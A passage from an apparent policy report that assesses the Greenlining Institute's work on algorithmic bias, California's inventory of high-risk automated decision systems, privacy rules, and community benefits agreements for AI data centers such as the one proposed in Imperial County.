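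These results are evidence against the claim that lenders' software treats similar applicants very differently. They are much weaker evidence against the argument about inputs. If past exclusion left Black families with less wealth and lower credit scores, a model can treat applicants with the same score alike and still pass that disadvantage on.

### Audits and impact assessments

Le and Moya want laws requiring companies and agencies to assess the effects of their systems and consult the people affected. Outside auditors would check the software and its data for bias. The rules would cover employment, education, insurance, banking, health care, housing and public agencies. In its 2025 letter, the Greenlining Institute also asked for a right to sue or opt out. It wanted regulators to have the power to fine developers that fail an assessment and to keep those developers' products off the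 market.

Cost is a serious objection. In 2024 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed risk assessments for the algorithms that California's agencies use in important decisions. Legislative staff estimated in three analyses that this would cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more, CalMatters (2025) reported. The Institute answers that bad systems are expensive too, and that Michigan spent $44.4 million on one. But one expensive failure doesn't show that auditing every system is worthwhile. The case for audits is stronger if they cover only decisions that can deprive someone of a home, a job or a benefit, though Le and Moya acknowledge that people disagree about the scope.

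Another objection is that disclosure could expose companies' trade secrets. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its analysis of a later bill on automated decisions that state law treats a formula or program as a trade secret if it has value because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This objection is easier to answer, since an auditor or a court can inspect a model in confidence. It is stronger against the 2025 letter, in which the Institute asked that the logic of life-changing decisions be public.

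### Race-conscious algorithms

Many companies leave race out of their models to avoid lawsuits, which Le and Moya think is a mistake. Proxies can reveal race anyway, and removing every proxy makes the model less accurate. A race-conscious algorithm can instead correct for information that predicts less well for one group than another. In one experiment they cite, high school grades and test scores were weaker predictors of college success for Black students. With a model that included applicants' race, a college could admit twice as many Black students as with a race-blind one, without lowering the class's predicted grades. Alice Lee developed the idea into a policy framework in a 2023 paper on the Greenlining Institute's website.

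The main objection is that two applicants with identical files could get different scores because one is Black and the other White, which would violate equal treatment. Under Le and Moya's own definition, using race as a basis for a decision is disparate treatment. They recognized this barrier and proposed legal safe harbors for particular uses of race data.

The law has since moved further away from them. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which rules out the use in their example. The decision was not about lending, but federal credit law already barred lenders from basing loan decisions on race. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcement against disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for recipients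 of federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and people can still bring such claims under the Fair Housing Act. But lenders now have less reason to worry about unequal results, while their reasons to keep race out of their models remain as strong. The Greenlining Institute (2025) described "a chilling effect on expanding equity programs and policies, even in progressive states".

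The best reply is to use race to check a model, not to score people. Los Angeles County does something like this with software that predicts which children in neglect cases will enter foster care. According to *Building Fairer Futures* (Le and Espinoza, 2024), staff look for Black children whom the software wrongly marked as high-risk and study those cases to improve it. A lender could likewise compare its prices by race without showing race to the model. This proposal is more modest than the one in the admissions experiment and gives up some of the promised gain in accuracy, but it is much easier to defend.

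### CalEnviroScreen and algorithmic greenlining

Algorithmic greenlining means designing automated systems to direct resources to disadvantaged communities. The program's model for this is CalEnviroScreen, a tool the California Environmental Protection Agency built to identify the communities most burdened by pollution and poverty. California uses it to distribute climate money. SB 535, a law Greenlining backed in 2012, reserved 25 percent of the state's greenhouse gas fund for those communities.

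The tool ranks about 8,000 census tracts on 21 indicators and combines the rankings into two scores:

- **Pollution burden** covers exposures, such as ozone and diesel exhaust, and environmental effects, such as waste sites. Environmental effects get half the weight of exposures.
- **Population characteristics** covers health, such as asthma and low birth weight, and social conditions, such as poverty, unemployment, schooling, housing costs and limited English.

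The state multiplies the two scores, so a tract needs fairly high scores on both to rank near the top. On a scale of ten, a tract with two eights scores 64, while one with a ten and a six scores 60, although the sums are equal. The top quarter of tracts get priority for funding.

Le and Espinoza cite an estimate that the designation raised a tract's funding by 104 percent, or $2.08 billion in total over four years. The estimate comes from an audit in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Benjamin Huynh and colleagues, who also found that the results depended heavily on how officials built the model and that someone could manipulate it. Reasonable people could choose different indicators, which would send the money to different places. But every formula for sharing out money involves such choices, and residents can at least see and dispute them when the formula is public.

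A good tool can also be used for the wrong purpose. In 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission planned to distribute $2 billion in broadband grants using a model that favored profitable areas. After advocates objected, the commission used CalEnviroScreen instead. Le and Espinoza preferred the result but admitted that pollution is a poor indicator of who needs broadband. They would have kept the original model and changed its objective to favor places with low incomes, few devices and weak computer skills.

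CalEnviroScreen does not use race as an indicator. The first version, released in April 2013, included it, but officials removed it that September so that agencies barred from considering race could use the tool. The money still goes disproportionately to Black and Latino neighborhoods, because pollution and poverty are concentrated there. Place therefore acts as a proxy for race, as ZIP codes do in lending, but here it benefits residents.

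The program's most successful algorithm is therefore race-blind, which weakens the claim that fairness requires race as an input. For public spending, at least, using need and location can achieve much of what using race would, with far less legal risk. But a tract score misses a Black family in a prosperous neighborhood, and it cannot correct a test that predicts poorly for Black students. Officials also need race data afterward to learn who benefited.

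### From AB 13 to an inventory

The program was seeking a law on biased algorithms before the 2021 report came out. Greenlining sponsored AB 13, a December 2020 bill that would have made businesses test their automated decision systems for bias, according to the Greenlining Institute's *Concerns over biased algorithms grow as computers make more decisions*. The bill did not become law.

AB 302, which Greenlining also sponsored, required much less. The California Department of Technology had to list the "high-risk" systems that state agencies use, meaning those that assist or replace human judgment in decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no opposition, perhaps because the bill didn't require anyone to change or stop using a system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2023. Le argued in Greenlining's *Governor Gavin Newsom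 Signs Key Equity-Driven Legislation into State Law* that the state could not prevent biased decisions without knowing where it used such systems.

Of the 204 agencies in the first inventory, 198 replied, and none reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). This was hard to believe, because the corrections department had used COMPAS, a tool for assessing prisoners, for at least a decade. In late 2020 the unemployment agency had also paused benefits for 1.1 million people after software gave applicants fraud scores, and about 600,000 of the claims turned out to be legitimate. The technology department's Jonathan Porat told CalMatters that it relied on agencies to interpret the law and report accurately. The unemployment agency would not say whether it still used the software, arguing that the information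 could help criminals.

The second inventory, released in June 2026, was better. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use:

- three corrections tools, including COMPAS, that guide rehabilitation and parole
- two programs that look for cheating by California State University students
- the unemployment agency's fraud detector

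KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reported that the department attributed the change to closer questioning of the agencies. But the department held follow-up interviews with agencies that had already reported a system, so a false "no" could still go undetected. Six other agencies reported systems and then withdrew them, with the department's agreement.

Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, who research surveillance and privacy, argued in CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026) that self-reporting cannot work without checks or penalties. They named two systems still missing from the inventory, one of which had led to cuts in home care for disabled people. They also argued that an inventory makes automated decisions look normal when the state should be asking whether to use them at all. Their criticism of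 self-reporting is convincing, but their objection to an inventory is harder to accept in full because it is difficult to restrict systems that nobody has identified.

The larger gap for the program's purposes is that the inventory contains almost no evidence about bias. The university acknowledged studies showing that its AI-writing detector may wrongly flag non-native English speakers. The unemployment agency promised to analyze any bias it found, but gave no error rates by race. Newsom vetoed a stronger bill on buying standards in 2024, and in May 2026 legislators killed another that would have stopped state employees from relying solely on an automated system for a decision. SB 719 would only extend the inventory from 2029 to 2032, according to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2026).

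### Le on the privacy board

Le also had a chance to write rules for businesses at the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020 through Proposition 24. The California Attorney General's *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* (2021) records that Assembly Speaker Anthony Rendon named Le to the agency's first five-member board on March 17, 2021. Le was still a member at the March 2024 meeting, according to the agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024), but had left by July 24, 2025. Brandie Nonnecke, whom the next Speaker appointed, seems to have taken the seat.

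Le served on the subcommittee that drafted the rules on automated decisions. The December 2023 draft would have required businesses to offer an opt-out before using automated decision-making technology to profile employees, job applicants or people in public places. According to Consumer Watchdog, Le told a meeting that businesses had a lot of power and "we want to see that you're using it responsibly".

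Some industry groups argued that the agency had no authority to write such rules, because the privacy law mentioned automated decisions only vaguely. Kloczko, in *CA Privacy Agency Rolls Out Preliminary AI Regs*, replied that the law expressly tells the agency to regulate access and opt-out rights for this technology. The agency could therefore write rules, though how far they could go remained unsettled. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, thought the board was going beyond the law. He voted against the revised draft, which passed 3 to 2 in March 2024, according to Consumer Watchdog. His objection is harder to dismiss than the industry's, because he had no obvious interest in weakening his own measure.

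The board narrowed the rules considerably in the spring of 2025. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told LAist that the drafts had grown weaker with each round, apparently under pressure from the technology industry. The agency said it wanted simpler rules and lower costs for business. It dropped broader protections for decisions involving a person's location or biometric data, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms*. The board, without Le, unanimously adopted the final version on July 24, 2025.

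Consumer Watchdog, though critical, acknowledged that Californians would have more protection than people in most states. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, jobs, education and health care, and companies must comply by January 2027. But they apply only to technology that replaces or nearly replaces human judgment. A lender can keep using a model without offering an opt-out if its employees genuinely review each recommendation and have the power to change it.

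## Technology in the wider economic strategy, and the turn to data centers

Greenlining works on broadband and algorithms because it wants to close the racial wealth gap. In 2022 the median White family in the United States had about $285,000 in wealth, the median Hispanic family $61,600 and the median Black family $44,900, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances.

The Greenlining Institute's *Leveraging Technology to Build Generational Wealth* connects technology to that gap in two ways. Internet access should bring better schooling, higher wages, remote work, online banking and support for small businesses. Fair automated decisions should make it easier to get credit, a job or a home. Both should then increase household wealth.

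The evidence is strongest for the early steps. White adults are more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to have broadband at home, and automated systems have wrongly cut off people's benefits. But recent mortgage studies found only small differences in how lenders treat similar applicants, so fairer lending software would probably not narrow the wealth gap much by itself. The Institute gives no estimate of how much an internet connection adds to a family's income or savings. Town Link's main results were counts of laptops, courses and students, which do not show whether anyone earned more afterward.

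Cheaper internet service alone would do little to narrow the racial wealth gap. A family that paid $10 a month instead of $60 would save $600 a year, or $12,000 over 20 years, which is 5 percent of the difference in wealth between the median White and Black families. Most of the effect would have to come through jobs, credit and homes.

More credit does not always mean more wealth either, because a bad loan can cost a family its house. Greenlining saw this danger before the housing crash. In February 2004, it met with 15 financial institutions and several regulators and asked the banks to accept a fiduciary duty to borrowers, which would require putting the borrower's interests first. No bank agreed, according to the Greenlining Institute.

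### The program's place in the Institute

The program's main proposal on credit is to update the Community Reinvestment Act, the 1977 law against redlining, to also address algorithmic bias and unregulated financial technology. Under the act, federal regulators grade how well a bank serves the areas where it takes deposits, including their low- and moderate-income neighborhoods, and consider its record when it applies to merge. The case for covering financial technology is fairly strong, since an online lender that takes no deposits can avoid the act entirely. It is less clear that regulators would detect biased software under the act, because their grades depend on the incomes of borrowers and neighborhoods, not on race.

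The Greenlining Institute's *1 Year Bridge Plan*, written after July 2025, lists uncertain funding, limited internal capacity and leadership changes among the Institute's difficulties. Max Vargas became president and chief executive in September 2025, and Kirin Kumar became vice president of policy in February 2026. The plan warns that unregulated AI and financial technology threaten low-income communities of color, but it sets no separate goals for technology. It lists "equitable AI" among the policies to protect, along with energy affordability, clean transportation and access to financial services.

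The 2026 menu on the Greenlining Institute's *News & Updates* page lists economic equity, climate equity and several other areas of work, but no technology program. Technology work continued, since Liza Paudel still had a tech equity title, but it seems to have become a specialty within economic policy. The Institute's anniversary history also treats it that way. Banking remains a larger concern. In May 2026, a week after Paudel's first post in a planned series on AI infrastructure, the Institute published a set of Greenlined Banking Standards.

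### Imperial County's data center

That post extended the program's work to data centers, the warehouses of servers that run AI models. In *The AI Data Center Boom, Redlining’s Long Shadow*, Paudel argued that redlining left communities of color with pollution and too little investment. Developers looking for cheap land and weak regulation now find both in these communities. Residents face higher power bills, strained water supplies and exhaust from diesel generators, while most of the profits go elsewhere. Nondisclosure agreements often hide the terms until officials have approved them.

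Paudel claims that data centers go overwhelmingly to communities of color but gives no figures, and the claim is probably too broad. Virginia is the world's largest data center market, and the center of its industry, Loudoun County, is one of the richest counties in the United States. Better data would be hard to get. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition warns in *The Local Costs of the AI Boom* that public maps are incomplete, partly because companies hide their sites.

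Paudel's main example is in Imperial County, a mostly Latino farming county on the Mexican border. Sebastian Rucci, a lawyer from Huntington Beach, wants to build a $10 billion, nearly one-million-square-foot data center there, next to a residential neighborhood. It could use almost twice as much electricity as the whole county used in 2024, and 750,000 gallons of water a day, according to KPBS's *The plan to build a massive data center in Imperial County* (2026). The area already has high rates of pollution and childhood asthma, so the example fits Paudel's argument about unequal burdens. It is a weaker example of redlining, because the 1930s maps covered cities and Paudel offers no evidence that banks redlined this site.

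Rucci designed the project to qualify for automatic permits, which require no study under the California Environmental Quality Act. The City of Imperial sued the county over this in December 2025, KPBS (2025) reported. In April 2026 the county supervisors nevertheless let Rucci merge the lots he needed. (Paudel describes the city's suit as a response to that approval, but it began four months earlier.)

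The supervisors then changed course and in June froze data center approvals for 45 days. In July they extended the freeze by ten and a half months. On August 28, the county announced that a court had set the freeze aside (Imperial County, 2026). *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reports that the county had not shown an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, which an emergency freeze requires.

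On September 9 Judge Brooks Anderholt also overturned the April approval, because the county had split one project into pieces and so avoided reviewing the whole. Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, adds that Rucci planned to seek a new trial or appeal and was considering sites with no homes nearby. On October 6 the supervisors reinstated the freeze. Suzuki's *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers* (2026) reports that two of them wanted a special election on the issue. Unless Rucci gets the ruling reversed, the project can go ahead at this site only after a full environmental review.

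### Jobs, taxes and costs

According to CalMatters, Rucci promises 2,500 construction jobs, 100 permanent jobs, $72.5 million in one-time sales tax and $28.7 million a year in other taxes. He also argues that the county's zoning already allows industrial projects with worse effects. This is a serious offer for a poor rural county. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, which is skeptical of data centers, accepts that a handful of lasting jobs could make a big difference in a small town.

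The county estimated that the new tax revenue would be only about $12 million a year, according to Bot Mutiny. That is about $67 for each of the county's roughly 180,000 residents. If the data center raised residents' power bills by more than about $5.50 per person a month, the increase would exceed the new revenue. In January 2026 the local utility had few answers about the effect on energy prices, KPBS (2026) reported, so the supervisors approved the lot merger without a good estimate of whether residents would gain or lose money overall.

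The promised number of permanent jobs is believable but small. A 2017 report sponsored by a U.S. Chamber of Commerce technology group estimated that a typical data center employs about 1,700 local workers during construction and about 150 afterward. An industry association's report found that each data center job supports more than six others. NCRC points out that this figure includes spending along the whole supply chain, so most of the extra jobs are probably elsewhere.

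Groups that want a moratorium argue that no local agreement can cover the full cost. Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) calls for a halt to new construction until regulators address the effects on power, water and household bills. Utilities spread the cost of new lines and power plants over all their customers, including households in towns that never negotiated with the developer. Exelon, a utility company, calculated that exempting one 480-megawatt customer from grid charges would shift $121 million a year to its residential customers, or $25.57 per household.

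Food & Water Watch is less convincing when it cites the 31 percent rise in residential electricity prices between 2020 and 2025. Overall consumer prices rose by about a quarter over those years, so data centers can't explain most of the increase. But the point about shared costs is a difficulty for Greenlining, because a contract with one community does not protect the utility's other customers. State law is better suited to protecting them. A bill by State Senator Steve Padilla, which had passed the California Senate by June 2026, would make large data centers pay their energy costs up front and stop them from passing those costs on.

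### Whether residents can bargain

Greenlining proposes community benefits agreements, the kind of contract it once negotiated with telephone companies. Paudel wants these agreements to require local hiring, technical training, community investment funds and environmental monitoring, with consequences for companies that break their commitments. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* makes the same case in much more detail. The federation also publishes a profile of Paudel, and the two texts share some wording, so the memo is probably not independent support.

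The case rests on timing, because AI companies are in a hurry and a town that can delay a permit has bargaining power. Local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to a count cited by the federation. Residents have since gained political power. On November 3, 2026, at least 33 of about 40 towns and cities voted to restrict data centers, according to *Data centers were on the ballot across the nation. They got crushed* (2026), a USA Today story reprinted by Inland News Today. Imperial County voters had already rejected a water and power board candidate who had data center backing, and Calexico's city council voted for a ban in September.

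These votes show that residents can stop a project, but not that they want to bargain over one. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the NAACP and a research center surveyed nearly 100 residents. Mendoza notes in *A Review of Recent Reports on Data Centers* that a plurality opposed data centers in their community even if developers addressed some of their concerns. The survey was small, but it found residents whom a benefits agreement would not satisfy.

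The federation advises a negotiating coalition to leave out "intractable opponents", along with people who would support the project without an agreement. This may be sensible tactics, but it is hard to reconcile with Paudel's call for community self-determination. Paudel's post opens with an Imperial County crowd chanting "No data center!", and the federation's advice would exclude many of those people from the coalition, even though their anger gives the negotiators leverage.

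The federation also says that communities should not pursue an agreement once permits are in place. Paudel recommended agreements in May 2026, a month after Imperial County had approved the lot merger, so the best time to negotiate had probably passed. The September ruling gave residents a second chance, since the county must now review the whole project. That chance came from a lawsuit, which suggests that agreements work best where someone can credibly threaten to stop construction. A temporary moratorium can provide that threat, so agreements and moratoriums conflict less than they first appear to, unless residents want the halt to be permanent.

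### Whether companies keep their promises

Rucci's plans for water show why advocates want binding terms. For months his company promised to run the data center on recycled wastewater, without drawing on the Colorado River. In June 2026 it sued the Imperial Irrigation District for 260 million gallons of river water a year. The company called the lawsuit a last resort, because two cities had backed out of talks about recycled water. Rucci also offered to stop irrigating 160 acres of farmland so that total demand would not rise. The exchange may be fair, but nobody could hold the company to its original pledge.

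The best example of a stronger agreement comes from Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where the city signed one with the developers of an AI data center in late 2025. The Federation of American Scientists describes its main terms:

- $20 million for the community, secured by a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the developer does not) or by a guarantee from a company worth at least $100 million
- a limit of 20,000 gallons of city water a day for each campus
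- entirely clean electricity, with penalties of $2.5 million to $10 million per building

The water limit is less than 3 percent of what the Imperial project expects to use. But the Lancaster agreement has no specific hiring targets, no independent community board and no air monitoring. The federation blames these gaps on negotiating late, after demolition had begun. The agreement is an example of what a city can get in writing, but it is too recent to tell whether the developers will comply over the life of the buildings.

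### The bank agreements and the $800 billion

Paudel cites Greenlining's record with banks as evidence that agreements work. In 1992, under pressure from the Greenlining Coalition, Sumitomo Bank of California doubled a ten-year lending commitment to low-income home buyers and small businesses, from $500 million to $1 billion. In 1995, Wells Fargo pledged $45 billion over ten years for affordable housing, small businesses and community development. The San Jose Mercury News attributed that pledge to "non-stop pressure" from Greenlining and other groups.

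Bank mergers and data centers both need official approval, which gives critics a chance to object. But a bank earns interest on the loans it promises to make, so keeping its promise may cost it little. A limit on water use or a fund for neighbors is only an expense to a data center developer, who has more reason to resist it. A bank also has to answer to regulators about its lending for as long as it operates, while a community loses much of its leverage once the data center is running.

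The Greenlining Institute says in its anniversary history that it has "successfully advocated and negotiated" more than $800 billion in corporate and public investments in formerly redlined neighborhoods, but it does not explain how it reached that total. The amounts named in the history, including the two bank commitments, climate funds and money for electric vehicles, add up to no more than about $57 billion, or 7 percent of the total. Pledges from other banks could make up the rest, but the history does not list them.

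The figure also combines different kinds of money. A borrower has to repay a loan, so a $300,000 mortgage does not make a family $300,000 richer. Some of the money was public, and other groups helped win it. The description of where the money went is also imprecise, because Sumitomo's commitment was to low-income buyers and small businesses, not all of whom are in formerly redlined neighborhoods.

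The history also does not separate what banks pledged from what they lent, or estimate what they would have lent anyway. Sumitomo had already committed $500 million before it doubled the sum, so Greenlining's pressure added at most $500 million of the $1 billion, and less if the bank fell short or would have expanded its lending regardless. The history gives no starting figure for Wells Fargo. The $800 billion is therefore better read as the total of commitments Greenlining had some part in than as a measure of its effect. SBC's 2005 promise to increase its charitable giving is easier to judge, because the regulator recorded what the companies were already giving.
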